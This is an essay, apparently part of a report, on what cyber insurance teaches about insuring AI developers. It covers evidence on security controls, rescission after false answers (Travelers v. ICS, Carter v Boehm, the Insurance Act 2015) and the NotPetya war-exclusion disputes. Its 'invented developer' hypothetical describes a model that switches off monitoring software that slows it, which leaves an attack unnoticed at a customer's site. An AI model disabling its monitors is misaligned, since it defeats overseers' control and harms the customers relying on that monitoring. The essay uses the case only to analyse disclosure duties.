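According to *How Cyber Insurance Shapes Incident Response*, insurers control which investigators get work after a cyber incident, negotiate prices in advance and stop sending business to firms that perform badly. They could use the same power to demand a written account of what went wrong. But that account might also be used as evidence against the customer, and the insurer might have to pay the resulting claim.

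Schwarcz and Wolff also worry that a single flaw could hit many customers at once. This risk is one reason insurers limit cover and exclude some state-backed attacks.

Together, the premises explain well why good security earns so little discount, but they do not show that insurers have no effect on security. An insurer can refuse to cover companies without MFA if it is confident that MFA helps, but to set the right discount it must also know how much MFA reduces losses. The ransomware years suggest that insurers can require MFA even when they cannot work out the right discount for it.

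### Whether the required controls reduce losses

The broker Marsh McLennan's study of questionnaires and claims is the most detailed evidence on particular controls. It used American claims from November 2020 to November 2021, including incidents that customers reported but that led to no insured loss. For each control, the study divided the chance of an incident among companies without the control by the chance among companies with it, so a ratio of 2 means that companies without the control were twice as likely to have an incident.

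| Control | Ratio | Companies that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening: enforcing secure settings automatically | 5.58 | 96% |
| Managing administrator privileges on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced security software on staff computers | 2.23 | 82% |
| Fixing high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Sending staff fake phishing emails at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
| Fixing critical flaws within seven days | 1.57 | 53% |

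These ratios probably overstate the effect of each control. Marsh McLennan analysed each control separately, but companies that have one tend to have others. Only 4 per cent of companies lacked hardening, and a company that lacks something so common may be careless in many other ways. The ratio for hardening may also be based on few incidents. In a sample of 1,000 companies, 40 would lack hardening. If 2 per cent of the others had an incident, four or five incidents among those 40 would produce a ratio of about 5.58.

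The two rows on fixing flaws show the same problem. Critical flaws are more dangerous than high-severity ones, yet fixing critical flaws quickly has the lower ratio. This is likely because nearly all companies fix critical flaws first. The 24 per cent that also fix high-severity flaws within a week are probably unusually diligent, and have fewer incidents partly for that reason.

Later results are more modest. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that each 25 per cent increase in the share of staff computers with intrusion-detection software went with a further 10 per cent fall in the likelihood of a breach. Companies with phishing-resistant MFA were 9 per cent less likely to have a breach than those with weaker MFA. Recamara's *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims* reports that, in the same research,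 companies that rehearsed their response to an attack were 13 per cent less likely to have a serious incident.

Some other figures look much more impressive. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says that organisations with the controls in Cyber Essentials, a government certification scheme, make 92 per cent fewer insurance claims. But only a little over 50,000 of about 5.5 million companies had signed up by 2025, and those that volunteer are probably more careful than the rest. Another study found that the average claim was 97.5 per cent smaller when a company paid outside specialists to monitor its network than when its own staff used detection software. Seymour and Woods, who cite this result, work for Coalition, which sells such a service.

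None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the insurer. A company with MFA might have fewer losses because MFA works, or because careful companies tend to have it. Even if MFA does work, the company might have installed it without any pressure from an insurer.

A better method is to follow companies before and after they buy insurance and compare them with similar companies that never buy it. Marsh's *MythBusters*, a 2026 study with the University of St. Gallen, did this using more than ten years of data on clients with revenues under $1 billion. It grouped companies whose risk had followed a similar path before any of them bought cover, adjusted for size, industry and location, and compared how often buyers and non-buyers suffered ransomware attacks.

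Marsh examined whether insurance attracts ransomware attackers, who might expect an insured company to pay, and found no evidence that it does. The title of its study says that buying cover "doesn't change" the risk. This is reassuring for customers, but it also suggests that insurers' requirements do not greatly reduce ransomware attacks. If they did, the rate should have fallen after companies bought cover.

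The study does not rule out a benefit, though. Much of the data probably comes from years when insurers demanded little. Some companies may also have improved their security before buying a policy, to qualify for it. And a company without cyber insurance has less reason to tell its broker about an attack. If Marsh missed some attacks on uninsured companies, the insured ones would look worse in comparison than they were.

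The study that Ning summarises similarly found no evidence that companies became riskier after buying insurance, whether it measured risk by security scores or by incidents. Moral hazard therefore seems small in cyber insurance, so even a modest benefit from required controls could leave companies safer than they would be without insurance.

Broader trends do not show whether insurers improved their clients' security. Chubb's *Cyber Claims Report* (2026) links a large fall in the frequency of American claims between 2020 and 2022 to better security among its clients. But Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) says that businesses are now twice as likely to have an incident as five years ago, despite spending more on security. Attackers also changed over these years, and neither trend includes a comparison with similar companies that insurers did not influence.

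### Which premises apply to AI developers

Deployers are much like ordinary cyber customers: there are many of them and most will buy fairly small policies, so an insurer will be tempted to send each one a form. Some basic questions would still be useful. In a 2025 IBM study cited by Schwarcz and Wolff, 13 per cent of companies said they had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97 per cent of those had no access controls for their AI systems.

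Frontier developers, like nuclear reactors, are few enough for an insurer to examine each one closely, and their premiums could cover the cost. If a thorough examination cost $500,000, an insurer could pay for it out of a $10 million premium but not a $20,000 one. An insurer of frontier developers could therefore do without questionnaires much more easily than a cyber insurer can.

Having so few customers makes the shortage of data worse. Marsh McLennan could compare companies with and without a control because it had a large set of clients. With only a handful of frontier developers, even complete reporting of incidents would not support a comparison of that kind. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argue that claims data will always lag behind the technology, and that insurers should set prices partly by testing AI systems directly. (Several of Trout's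 co-authors work for insurers or brokers.)

The premise about controls also applies strongly to AI. Cyber insurers had decades of security practice to draw on and still seem to have misjudged which controls mattered most. For AI, Schwarcz and Wolff find little agreement beyond broad ideas such as audits, testing and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The gap is smaller for protecting models from theft, which is largely ordinary computer security, and much larger for safeguards meant to stop a model from causing harm on its own.

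It is less clear whether competition would make AI insurers lenient. Few insurers may be willing to offer a frontier developer a large policy, so the developer might struggle to find one that asks for less, though it could still go without cover. Cyber insurers became strict only after ransomware caused them heavy losses. If AI insurers also wait for such losses, they will not tighten their terms until after the first disaster.

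Lawyers have at least as much reason to keep the details of an AI accident confidential as those of a cyberattack. Secrecy would hurt insurers more after an AI accident, because there are so few that insurers would learn more from each one. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured report on what went wrong before they settle a major claim. An insurer could write that requirement into the policy while the developer still needs the insurer's agreement to get cover.

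## Travelers v. International Control Services: when an applicant's statements are false

Insurers that assess applicants by questionnaire need a way to discourage false answers. Their strongest remedy is rescission, which cancels the policy from its start. Travelers v. International Control Services, a short 2022 lawsuit in Illinois, became a standard example in cyber insurance, although the parties settled before a court decided who was right.

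### What the company attested

In December 2020 attackers used an administrator's username and password to get into the systems of International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Decatur, Illinois, with about 150 employees. When ICS applied to Travelers for cyber insurance, it disclosed the attack and said it had since improved its security, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022).

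Travelers asked International Control Services (ICS) twice about multi-factor authentication (MFA), which makes a stolen password much less useful. *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*, a commentary by the law firm Taft, quotes both questions. On the application form, ICS answered "yes" when asked whether it required MFA "for administrative or privileged access". On a separate attestation, it answered "yes" when asked whether it required MFA for all internal and remote administrator access to its computers and servers. The company's president, Dennis Espinoza, signed both forms in March 2022.

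The policy began on 4 April with a limit of $1 million. In May, attackers installed ransomware on an ICS server. Travelers investigated the claim and concluded that ICS had used MFA to protect only its firewall. Reed Smith (2022) reports that Travelers refused to pay. On 6 July it sued to rescind the policy, arguing that it would not have issued the policy if it had known the truth.

On 26 August, Travelers and ICS jointly asked the court to declare the policy void from its inception, with no cover for anyone's past, present or future claims. Espinoza signed for ICS, and each side paid its own legal costs, according to Insurance Journal (2022). The court entered the judgment on 30 August, according to Bortnick and Meer's *Practical Implications of Travelers v. ICS for Cyber Insurance Brokers, Carriers*. Because the parties agreed to the judgment, it sets no precedent on what counts as a false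 answer about MFA.

Lawyers and security specialists disagreed about who would have won. H-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2022), a newsletter from a body that shares security information among health organisations, said Travelers appeared to have a strong case. Illinois law helped Travelers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Misrepresentations and false warranties* lets an insurer void a policy over a false statement in the written application if the applicant meant to deceive, or if the statement, even an honest mistake, materially affected the insurer's decision to accept the risk.

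Taft pointed out, however, that both forms asked the signatory to certify the answers to the best of their knowledge and belief. Under the Illinois Appellate Court's decision in *Pekin Insurance Co. v. Adams*, this wording means the insurer has to show that the applicant did not believe the answer. If Espinoza believed that the company's technical staff had switched MFA on everywhere, Travelers might have lost. Taft also suggested that a password plus a security badge for the server room might count as MFA, but this argument seems weak because the attestation also covered remote access.

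Travelers already had a reason to check ICS's answers, because ICS had told it that attackers had used an administrator's password less than 18 months earlier. Multi-factor authentication is meant to stop that kind of attack. Bortnick and Meer advise applicants to keep evidence for their answers and insurers to use scans and test attacks, but the premium on a small policy is too low to pay for much of this.

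### Utmost good faith

The idea that an applicant must volunteer bad news goes back to a 1766 English case, *Carter v Boehm*. Roger Carter, the governor of Fort Marlborough, an East India Company post on Sumatra, bought £10,000 of cover in case a foreign enemy took the fort. The French had captured it a month before the London underwriter, Charles Boehm, signed the policy, but news from Sumatra took months to arrive.

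Boehm refused to pay because Carter had not disclosed how weak the fort was or how likely the French were to attack it. Boehm's lawyers stressed that Carter's own broker, under cross-examination, had doubted that Boehm would have taken the risk if he had seen two letters that the broker had not shown him. vLex's *Carter v Boehm* reproduces their argument.

The judge, Lord Mansfield, agreed with Boehm on the principle. Most of the facts that determine a risk are known only to the insured, so the underwriter has to trust the insured to disclose them. If the insured withholds one, even by mistake, the policy is void. Lawyers came to call this the duty of utmost good faith.

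But Carter won, because the war was public knowledge and Boehm had asked nothing about it or about the state of the fort. As Fenchurch Law's *The Good, the Bad & the Ugly* recounts, Mansfield held that an underwriter who objected to this silence should not have signed "with a secret reserve in his own mind to make it void". An applicant may stay silent about things the underwriter knows, ought to know or chooses not to ask about.

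Parliament wrote the duty into the Marine Insurance Act 1906, and the courts applied similar rules to other insurance. An insurer's only remedy was to void the whole policy, even for an applicant's innocent mistake. The Insurance Act 2015 abolished this general right to void a policy for lack of good faith (in the part titled *Good faith and contracting out*). For businesses, it replaced the old duty with a more detailed one.

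### The duty of fair presentation

Under the *Insurance Act 2015*, a British company must give the insurer a "fair presentation of the risk" before the contract begins. It must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know. A circumstance is material if it would influence a prudent insurer's decision whether to take the risk, or on what terms. A company that falls short of this can still comply if it discloses enough to show a prudent insurer the need to ask more questions.

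The company's statements of fact, such as "our tests found no serious problem", must be substantially correct, but its statements of belief, such as "we believe the model is safe", need only be made in good faith. The presentation must also be reasonably clear. According to the government's explanatory notes to the *Insurance Act 2015*, this rule is aimed partly at "data dumps", in which an applicant overwhelms the insurer with undigested information.

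A company's files and employees hold thousands of facts, so the Act has to define which of them the company knows. The company counts as knowing what its senior managers know and what whoever arranges its insurance knows. Senior managers are the people with a significant role in deciding how to run the business. An executive who suspects something and deliberately avoids confirming it also counts as knowing it.

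The company also "ought to know" whatever a reasonable search of the information available to it would have revealed. The search can include asking staff, brokers and others outside the company. This matters a great deal in technical businesses, where the people who understand the risk rarely fill in the insurance forms. But the search has limits. For example, according to the explanatory notes, it may not be expected to produce a confession from an employee who has been negligent.

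### Remedies that depend on fault

To get any remedy, the insurer must show that it would have refused the policy or offered different terms if the applicant had made a fair presentation. A schedule to the Act, *Insurers' remedies for qualifying breaches*, sets out the remedies.

If the insurer proves that the company broke the duty deliberately or recklessly, it can void the policy, refuse every claim and keep the premium. Otherwise, the remedy depends on what the insurer would have done if it had known the full facts. If it would have refused the risk, it can still void the policy but must return the premium. If it would have added an exclusion or a larger retention, the policy applies as though it contained that term.

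If it would have charged more, it can reduce the claim in proportion:

> share of the claim paid = premium actually charged ÷ premium the insurer would have charged

Suppose the insurer charged £2 million but would have charged £5 million had it known the truth. It received 40 per cent of the higher premium, so it pays £40 million of a £100 million claim and the company must cover the other £60 million. As well as reducing the payment, the insurer can apply any term it would have added to the policy. If it would have excluded the kind of loss that occurred, it pays nothing.

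This is fairer than voiding the whole policy over a small mistake, but it gives the two sides something new to argue about. Weightmans' *Insurance Act remedies for a breach of the duty of fair presentation* notes that the insurer's pricing models could be open to challenge, because the insurer must establish the premium it would have charged. A car insurer can look that up in its rating tables, but an insurer of AI developers has only a handful of customers and sets prices largely by judgement, so it may find it hard to prove that the premium would have been £5 million and not £3 million. At £3 million it would owe two thirds of the claim.

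### Material misrepresentation in California and New York

Most American states do not divide up a claim in this way. California's law is close to the old English law. Its Insurance Code requires each side to disclose in good faith the material facts that it knows and that the other side cannot find out. The insurer can rescind the policy for concealment, even if it was unintentional. Whether a fact is material depends on its probable and reasonable influence on the insurer in question.

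New York puts more of the burden on the insurer to ask. Its courts generally do not expect applicants to volunteer information the insurer didn't ask for, unless they conceal it fraudulently. Under section 3105 of the state's Insurance Law, a false answer is material only if the insurer, knowing the truth, would have refused "to make such contract". Courts have generally read this to include refusing to make the contract at the same price, so an insurer that would have charged more may still be able to rescind.

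| Question | United Kingdom | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a business volunteer material facts? | Yes, including those a reasonable search would reveal | Yes, if it knows them and the insurer cannot find them out | Generally not, unless its silence is fraudulent |
| When is a fact material? | It would influence a prudent insurer | It would probably have influenced this insurer | This insurer would have refused that contract |
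| What can follow from an honest error? | Usually a remedy that matches what the insurer would have done | Loss of the whole policy | Loss of the whole policy, if the false answer was material |

Proving materiality can take years. In another Travelers case, reported in August 2024, a federal judge in New York found that a building contractor had misstated its operations in its application, but refused to rescind the policy without a trial because Travelers had not shown that the misstatements were material (Mealey's, *Judgment Denied In Travelers’ Suit Seeking To Rescind Insured Contractor’s Policy*, 2024). Nearly two years later, the question of materiality had still not gone to trial, according to Mealey's *Judge* (2026).

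### An invented developer

A hypothetical developer applies for £100 million of liability cover for a model that does long tasks on customers' computers. The developer sends the insurer favourable results from nine safety tests. In a tenth test, two of its researchers found that the model sometimes switched off monitoring software that was slowing it down. They recorded the result in their team's files but did not tell the executives or the risk manager who prepared the application. The insurer charges a premium of £2 million. Six months later the model switches off monitoring software at a customer's site, an attack goes unnoticed, and the developer owes £100 million in damages.

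The tenth test is probably material. An insurer that accepted nine tests as evidence of safety can plausibly say that a contrary one would have changed its terms. The developer might reply that the test was a rough experiment on an earlier version of the model, or that it had since fixed the problem. Those would be good reasons to send the result with an explanation, but they justify leaving it out only if a prudent insurer would have ignored it. Nobody yet knows what a prudent insurer of frontier AI pays attention to. The Act refers to what people in a class of insurance generally understand a fair presentation to include, but this class is too new to have settled customs.

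In Britain, the next dispute would be over whose knowledge counts as the developer's. The two researchers are not senior management, so the developer did not "know" about the test in the Act's sense. If they had told the head of safety, who helps decide when to release models, the developer probably would have known. Even if they hadn't, a risk manager who is sending safety tests to an insurer can be expected to ask the research team whether there are any others. If a simple enquiry would have found the tenth test, the developer ought to have known about it.

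The researchers' silence does not by itself make the omission deliberate or reckless. If the risk manager was careless, and the insurer can show that it would have charged £5 million, it pays £40 million. If an executive read the tenth report and left it out knowing that it should be included, the insurer can refuse the whole claim and keep the £2 million.

The developer could do worse in California, where the insurer might rescind the whole policy over an unintentional omission. The insurer would argue that the company knows what its researchers know and should have passed on, as the law of agency usually holds. In New York, the wording of the application could decide the case. Giving nine results out of ten would be a false answer if the insurer asked for "the results of all safety tests", but a true one if it asked for "evidence of safety testing".

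A well-advised insurer would have asked for a list of every safety test on the model, including unfinished ones, with dates and versions. It would also have asked whether anyone on the research staff had objected to the release or recommended a delay, and required the head of research to sign the answers as well as the president. In the Travelers case, someone responsible for network security reportedly signed the application too. Interviews with a few researchers would be better still, because a bad result is harder to leave out when the insurer can ask the people who ran the test.

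Insurers that ask carelessly can also lose the right to rescind a policy over a false answer. In the Pekin case, Amanda Adams's application for renter's insurance listed no animals, although she had a Doberman that had already bitten a child. After it bit a second child, the insurer tried to rescind the policy. Adams said the insurer's agent had filled in "no" without asking her. The appeal court sent the case back for trial, remarking that if the agent didn't ask, the insurer arguably did not think the answer important. An AI insurer may meet the same objection if it copies a form from cyber insurance and never asks about dangerous behaviour by the model.

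If the application lists ten tests but encloses results for only nine, the British insurer is in a weaker position, because the list may be enough to put a prudent insurer on notice to ask for the missing one. The insurer may also be unable to complain that the developer omitted a result it had published, if the insurer's underwriters had ready access to the publication or would reasonably be expected to know of it.

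Timing is another problem with AI. The duty applies before the contract begins, and again when the policy is renewed or changed. If the researchers run the tenth test a week after the policy starts, this duty doesn't require the developer to report it until the next renewal or change. The same is true of tests on a new model, if the policy covers new models automatically. An insurer that wants to know sooner must write a continuing duty to report into the contract.

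### Does rescission make applicants honest?

The threat of losing cover is meant to make applicants tell the truth before anything goes wrong. How well it works depends on how often insurers catch dishonest applicants and how much those applicants then lose.

If the invented developer has a 5 per cent chance each year of a £100 million loss, the fair price of its cover is £5 million. Hiding the tenth test saves it £3 million in premium. If the insurer uncovered and proved every deliberate lie after a loss, the lie would cost the developer £5 million a year on average, so honesty would be cheaper. If the insurer uncovered only half, the lie would cost £2.5 million on average, which is less than it saves. The insurer has to catch more than 60 per cent of lies to make honesty cheaper.

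This calculation probably understates the deterrent for a healthy company, which fears one enormous uninsured loss more than its average annual cost suggests. Its executives may also fear prosecution for fraud. But the calculation overstates the deterrent for a judgment-proof developer. If the developer in this example had only £30 million, an uninsured catastrophe could cost it no more than that, or £1.5 million a year on average, so lying would save it money even if the insurer always found out.

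The proportionate remedy deters even less. With a 5 per cent chance of losing £60 million of cover, a careless omission costs the developer £3 million a year on average, the same amount it saves in premium. The developer has in effect bought 40 per cent of a policy. This is fair for an honest mistake, but it does not penalise the developer. Since the insurer will miss some omissions, a developer that makes only a half-hearted search saves money on average.

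Customers can also negotiate the remedy away. The Act restricts terms that leave a business worse off than the standard rules, but it lets insurers offer better ones. Airmic, a British association for risk managers, published a sample clause under which the customer pays the missing premium instead of accepting a smaller claim. With that clause, the invented developer would pay an extra £3 million after its £100 million loss and collect in full. On average this costs £150,000 a year, far less than the £3 million it saved. A large developer, with brokers competing for its business, may well be able to get such a clause.

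Even a severe penalty cannot make people disclose what they don't know. The American rule that voids a policy over an innocent mistake may encourage applicants to check their answers more carefully, but it cannot prevent mistakes that careful checking would miss. A reasonable search also won't find the result of a test that nobody has run. If the two researchers had never tried the tenth test, the developer would have had nothing to hide, and the insurer would have charged the same £2 million and paid the claim in full.

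That gives a developer a reason to test less, or at least to delay its most worrying tests until just after it renews its policy. The rule against deliberately avoiding the truth only partly solves this problem, because it applies only to executives who already suspect something specific is wrong. It is better for an insurer to require certain tests before it sells the policy, whatever the developer expects them to show.

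Rescission also comes too late to prevent the loss that exposes the false answer. Travelers learned about the missing MFA only after a ransomware attack on the server. If it had asked for proof in March, ICS might have switched MFA on to get the policy. By August, the only question left was who would pay for the damage. An insurer that can avoid a loss by rescinding the policy also has less to lose by trusting an applicant.

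### Victims and compulsory cover

When an insurer rescinds a liability policy, the people harmed may lose as much as the company that lied. If the hypothetical developer has £30 million of its own and owes victims £100 million, the victims can get up to £70 million if the insurer pays its 40 per cent, but at most £30 million if it voids the policy.

The Illinois Supreme Court's *Illinois State Bar Ass'n Mutual Insurance Co. v. Law Office of Tuzzolino* (2015) is a harsh example. Sam Tuzzolino, one of two partners in a Chicago law firm, had allegedly mishandled a client's lawsuits and offered him $670,000 to settle. Less than three months later, Tuzzolino renewed the firm's insurance and answered "no" when asked whether anyone in the firm knew of anything that might lead to a claim. His partner, Will Terpinas, learned of the problem about a month later and reported it immediately. The court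 still allowed the insurer to rescind the whole policy, which left Terpinas without cover and the client without the insurer that might have paid him.

Supporters of compulsory insurance reply that such schemes often stop insurers from refusing to pay victims because the policyholder was dishonest. Weightmans notes, for example, that Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988 makes motor insurers liable to pay injured third parties. American nuclear insurers give up most of their legal defences after a severe accident. But a requirement to buy insurance does not automatically bring this protection. Illinois already required law firms with limited liability to carry minimum cover or have their partners share liability. Justice Kilbride, dissenting in the Tuzzolino case, argued that voiding an innocent partner's policy defeated the purpose of those rules, and cited a 2003 New Jersey decision that had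 refused to do so, but the majority was not persuaded. A legislature that wants AI victims to be paid should therefore require it explicitly.

Dishonest developers would still face consequences under such a law, though these would not deter a judgment-proof developer. The insurer could pay the victims and then try to recover the money from the developer, but only up to what the developer had left. If the policy also covered the developer's own losses, the insurer could refuse to pay for those. It could also decline to renew the policy, and where the law requires cover, a developer that no insurer trusts would have to stop operating.

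However, the insurer would have a much stronger reason to investigate before selling the policy, because it would have to pay victims even if the developer had lied. It could no longer save money by accepting nine favourable tests and looking for the tenth only after a disaster. It would also raise premiums to cover the lies it expected to miss, and honest developers would pay part of that cost unless they could prove their answers were true.

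## NotPetya: from silent cyber cover to exclusions for state-backed attacks

Travelers could blame International Control Services for a false answer on a form, but the claims insurers fought after the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack were much larger and raised no question of honesty. The insurers relied on war exclusions with wording from the 1950s, and afterwards they rewrote their policies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this history of cyber insurance the industry's main model for what will happen with AI.

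### The attack and the bill

Many businesses in Ukraine use an accounting program called M.E.Doc to send tax data to the government. In 2017 hackers broke into its developer's systems and hid malware in the program's routine updates. The American drug company Merck had a server in Ukraine that checked for these updates automatically. On 27 June the malware infected about 10,000 computers in Merck's global network within 90 seconds, and eventually more than 40,000. These figures come from the opinion of the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023).

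NotPetya demanded a ransom, but its makers had not designed it to let victims recover their files, according to The Record's *Mondelez and Zurich reach settlement in NotPetya cyberattack insurance suit*. It spread to at least 64 countries, including Russia, and did about $10 billion of damage. The security firm ESET estimated that 80 per cent of the damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). In February 2018 several governments blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The White House called the attack part of Russia's effort to destabilise Ukraine.

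Property Claim Services estimated insurers' share of the loss at just under $3.3 billion, according to Artemis' *Merck & silent cyber impacts drove Petya industry loss*. *Petya cyber industry loss passes $3bn driven by Merck & silent cyber* (Evans, 2018) reported that roughly 90 per cent of the insured loss, then estimated at about $3 billion, fell under silent cover, which is cover for a risk that a policy neither names nor excludes and that the insurer has not priced. Most of the money was due under property policies, which companies buy mainly against dangers such as fire and storms.

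"Silent" is slightly misleading for the two best-known claims, because Merck's property policies counted the corruption of data and software as physical damage, and those of the food company Mondelez covered harm from malicious code. But neither company's policies mentioned a cyberattack by a foreign government, and the insurers had probably not charged for one on this scale.

Insurers don't examine risks they haven't noticed, even when they have a great deal at stake. Merck had $1.75 billion of cover above a $150 million deductible, three and a half times the liability cover at an American nuclear site, where the insurers send engineers to look for hazards. But a property underwriter in 2017 had little reason to ask whether a tax program in Ukraine could disable computers in New Jersey.

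### Merck v. ACE American

Merck claimed about $1.4 billion. In August 2018 it sued more than 30 insurers, according to its law firm, Covington (2023). The insurers that fought the case longest relied on an exclusion for loss caused by "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents. *How the NotPetya attack is reshaping cyber insurance* (Josephine Wolff, Brookings) traces the words "in time of peace or war" to Pearl Harbor. Some insurers had refused life insurance claims for people killed there, and the families argued that the United States had not declared war until the next day.

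The insurers' consultant, Kroll, concluded that people working for Russia were "very likely" behind NotPetya. Merck disputed this, but the courts never had to settle it, because they held that the exclusion would not apply even if Russia was responsible.

The trial judge ruled for Merck in December 2021. Because insurers knew that governments carried out cyberattacks but had not changed the exclusion's old wording, the judge found that Merck could reasonably expect it to apply only to traditional warfare. On appeal, the insurers conceded that "warlike" might not fit, but argued that "hostile" described any government action that showed ill will. The appeal judges rejected this on 1 May 2023. Courts read exclusions narrowly and give the customer the benefit of any doubt, so the judges held that the exclusion required military action.

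Older cases pointed the same way. One court had applied a similar exclusion when a flare dropped during military operations burned down a milk plant near Saigon. Another had refused to apply one when hijackers blew up a Pan Am airliner. In a 1922 case, two ships in a convoy collided. The court blamed bad navigation and held that the collision was not a war loss, even though the ships were in the convoy only because of the war.

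*What is Hostile or Warlike?*, by Kennedys, a law firm on the insurers' side, objects that the exclusion never uses the word "traditional" and that the trial judge ignored the meaning of "hostile". The objection has some force, because the appeal judges described NotPetya as wholly outside any armed conflict or military objective, which is hard to reconcile with what the White House had said about it. But the insurers chose the exclusion's wording and could have made it clearer. The appeal judges also declined to say which cyberattacks the exclusion might cover.

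More than 20 insurers had settled by then. The eight that appealed had been disputing $699 million, just under 40 per cent of Merck's cover. Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024) reports that the New Jersey Supreme Court agreed in July 2023 to hear the case. Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim* (2024) reports that the remaining insurers told the court on 3 January 2024, just before the hearing, that they had settled. The terms are confidential. The appeal ruling still stands, but the state's highest court never considered whether the war exclusion applied.

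### Mondelez v. Zurich

Mondelez, which makes Oreos, said that NotPetya had ruined 1,700 of its servers and 24,000 laptops, and claimed more than $100 million from Zurich under a property policy. Ferland's *Cyber Insurance* recounts the dispute from Mondelez's complaint. Zurich refused to pay, citing almost the same exclusion. It then withdrew the refusal and promised a $10 million advance, which it never paid. In October 2018 Zurich gave new reasons for refusing, and Mondelez sued that month.

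Ferland expected Zurich to have trouble proving that Russia was responsible, because a private company was unlikely to get intelligence agencies to testify or hand over classified reports. But Zurich only needed to show that Russian involvement was more likely than not.

No court answered the question. *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close* (Wood, 2022) reports that the two companies settled on 27 October 2022, the day their two-week trial was due to finish. The settlement came more than five years after the attack, and the companies did not disclose its terms.

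### The orders from Lloyd's

Lloyd's of London is a marketplace in which competing groups of investors, called syndicates, insure risks under common rules. In July 2019, while both lawsuits were under way, Lloyd's announced in *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures* that every policy would have to state whether it covered or excluded cyber losses. Britain's insurance supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, had already told insurers to reduce their unintended exposure to such losses.

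The order first applied to property policies starting on or after 1 January 2020, including those for ships, power stations, fine art and livestock. Its definition of cyber losses included accidents, such as lost data, as well as attacks. Lloyd's extended the order to liability insurance and reinsurance, and the last stage ended in July 2021, according to a Lloyd's (2022) presentation to a committee advising the US Treasury.

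An insurer could comply by adding a sentence that excluded cyber losses, without learning anything about its customers' computers. Customers who wanted the cover back then had to buy it separately, from underwriters who at least asked about security.

The second order, in August 2022, dealt with those separate cyber policies. Lloyd's worried about correlated losses, in which a single cause hits many policyholders at once. A property insurer can limit such losses by spreading its policies over many regions, but companies everywhere run the same software. A government that wants to disrupt another country may also try to cause as much damage as possible.

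Since 31 March 2023, new and renewed standalone cyber policies at Lloyd's have had to exclude state-backed attacks that are carried out as part of a war or that significantly impair a country. In the second case, insurers may still cover losses outside that country. Lloyd's *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024) summarises the permitted wordings and also applies the rules to broader policies with a cyber section. Since January 2025, a syndicate that wants to cover cyberattacks in a conventional war has had to do so explicitly, for example through a separate product.

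Lloyd's accepts that many state-backed attacks are small and that some enormous losses have other causes. A criminal gang or an accident like the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 could do as much damage as a state-backed attack. The rule therefore uses the attacker's identity as a rough guide to the size of the loss. Insurers outside Lloyd's did not have to follow the rule, and some syndicates complained that this put them at a disadvantage, according to DAC Beachcroft's *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions* (2024).

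### Four model exclusions

The Lloyd's Market Association, a trade body for the firms that run the syndicates, drafted four model exclusions in 2021 and revised them in January 2023. Insurers may adapt them. The mildest, *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2023), had become the most popular of the revised versions by May 2023, according to Insurance Journal's *Lloyd's Cyber War Exclusions* (2023). All four exclude war. They differ in how they treat cyberattacks by a state outside a war:

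| Model | Attacks that badly harm a country | Other state-backed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No. 1 | Excluded | Excluded |
| No. 2 | Excluded | Covered up to a separate, lower limit, or not at all if the policy states no limit |
| No. 3 | Excluded | Covered up to the policy limit |
| No. 4 | Excluded, except for effects on computers outside that country | Covered up to the policy limit |

In Nos. 2, 3 and 4 the exclusion depends on whether an attack has turned a country into an "impacted state". A country is an impacted state if the attack has had a "major detrimental impact" on its security or defence, or on its functioning by disrupting an essential service such as banks, health services or utilities. The models do not set a minimum number of victims, sum of money or length of time, so the parties may have to argue about what "major" means.

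If NotPetya made Ukraine an impacted state, No. 4 would exclude Merck's losses there but leave its losses in New Jersey covered. But the exception for computers abroad does not apply to attacks carried out as part of a war. Russia and Ukraine had been in armed conflict since 2014, so an insurer could argue that NotPetya was part of it and that none of Merck's losses were covered.

Under this type of wording, a company hit by Russia during the present war would keep cover for its computers in the United States or Britain only if the attack was not part of the war. Craig Dunn, an insurance specialist at the broker Aon, missed this condition when he told The Record that the company would lose cover for its computers in Ukraine but keep it for those in the other two countries. Since 2025, Lloyd's has banned standard cyber policies from covering war-related attacks outside the warring countries.

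Some insurers, including Chubb and AXA XL, avoid the concept of an impacted state, according to the Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber War Clauses* (2025), a list of wordings in use. Under the alternative that Lloyd's describes, the tests are whether a state responded with force and whether infrastructure failed widely. Both are easier to observe than how well a country is functioning.

### Deciding who did it

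Under the 2021 model exclusions, the main evidence that a state was responsible for an attack was whether the government of the country where the damaged computer was located had blamed another state. While the parties waited for that government's decision, *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 2* (2021) let the insurer rely on a reasonable inference about who was responsible, and provided that "no loss shall be paid". The American government took almost eight months to blame Russia for NotPetya, and a small company with wiped computers might not survive that long without its insurance money.

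Under the 2023 models, the insurer can no longer withhold payment on this ground. Both sides must consider whatever "objectively reasonable evidence" they have, which may include a government's statement. The insurer still has to prove that the exclusion applies, including that the attackers were part of a state or acted at its direction or under its control. Evidence that a government merely tolerated them would not be enough.

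Each model clause also has a version without an attribution rule. An insurer that uses this version must satisfy Lloyd's that it has another way to attribute attacks or doesn't need one, according to the Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber War & Cyber Operation Clauses Updated* (2023). *Clauses Updated* also lists several market wordings without an attribution rule, from insurers such as Beazley and Zurich. Victims of the same attack may therefore have different rights depending on whose policy they bought.

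### From silent cover to separate policies

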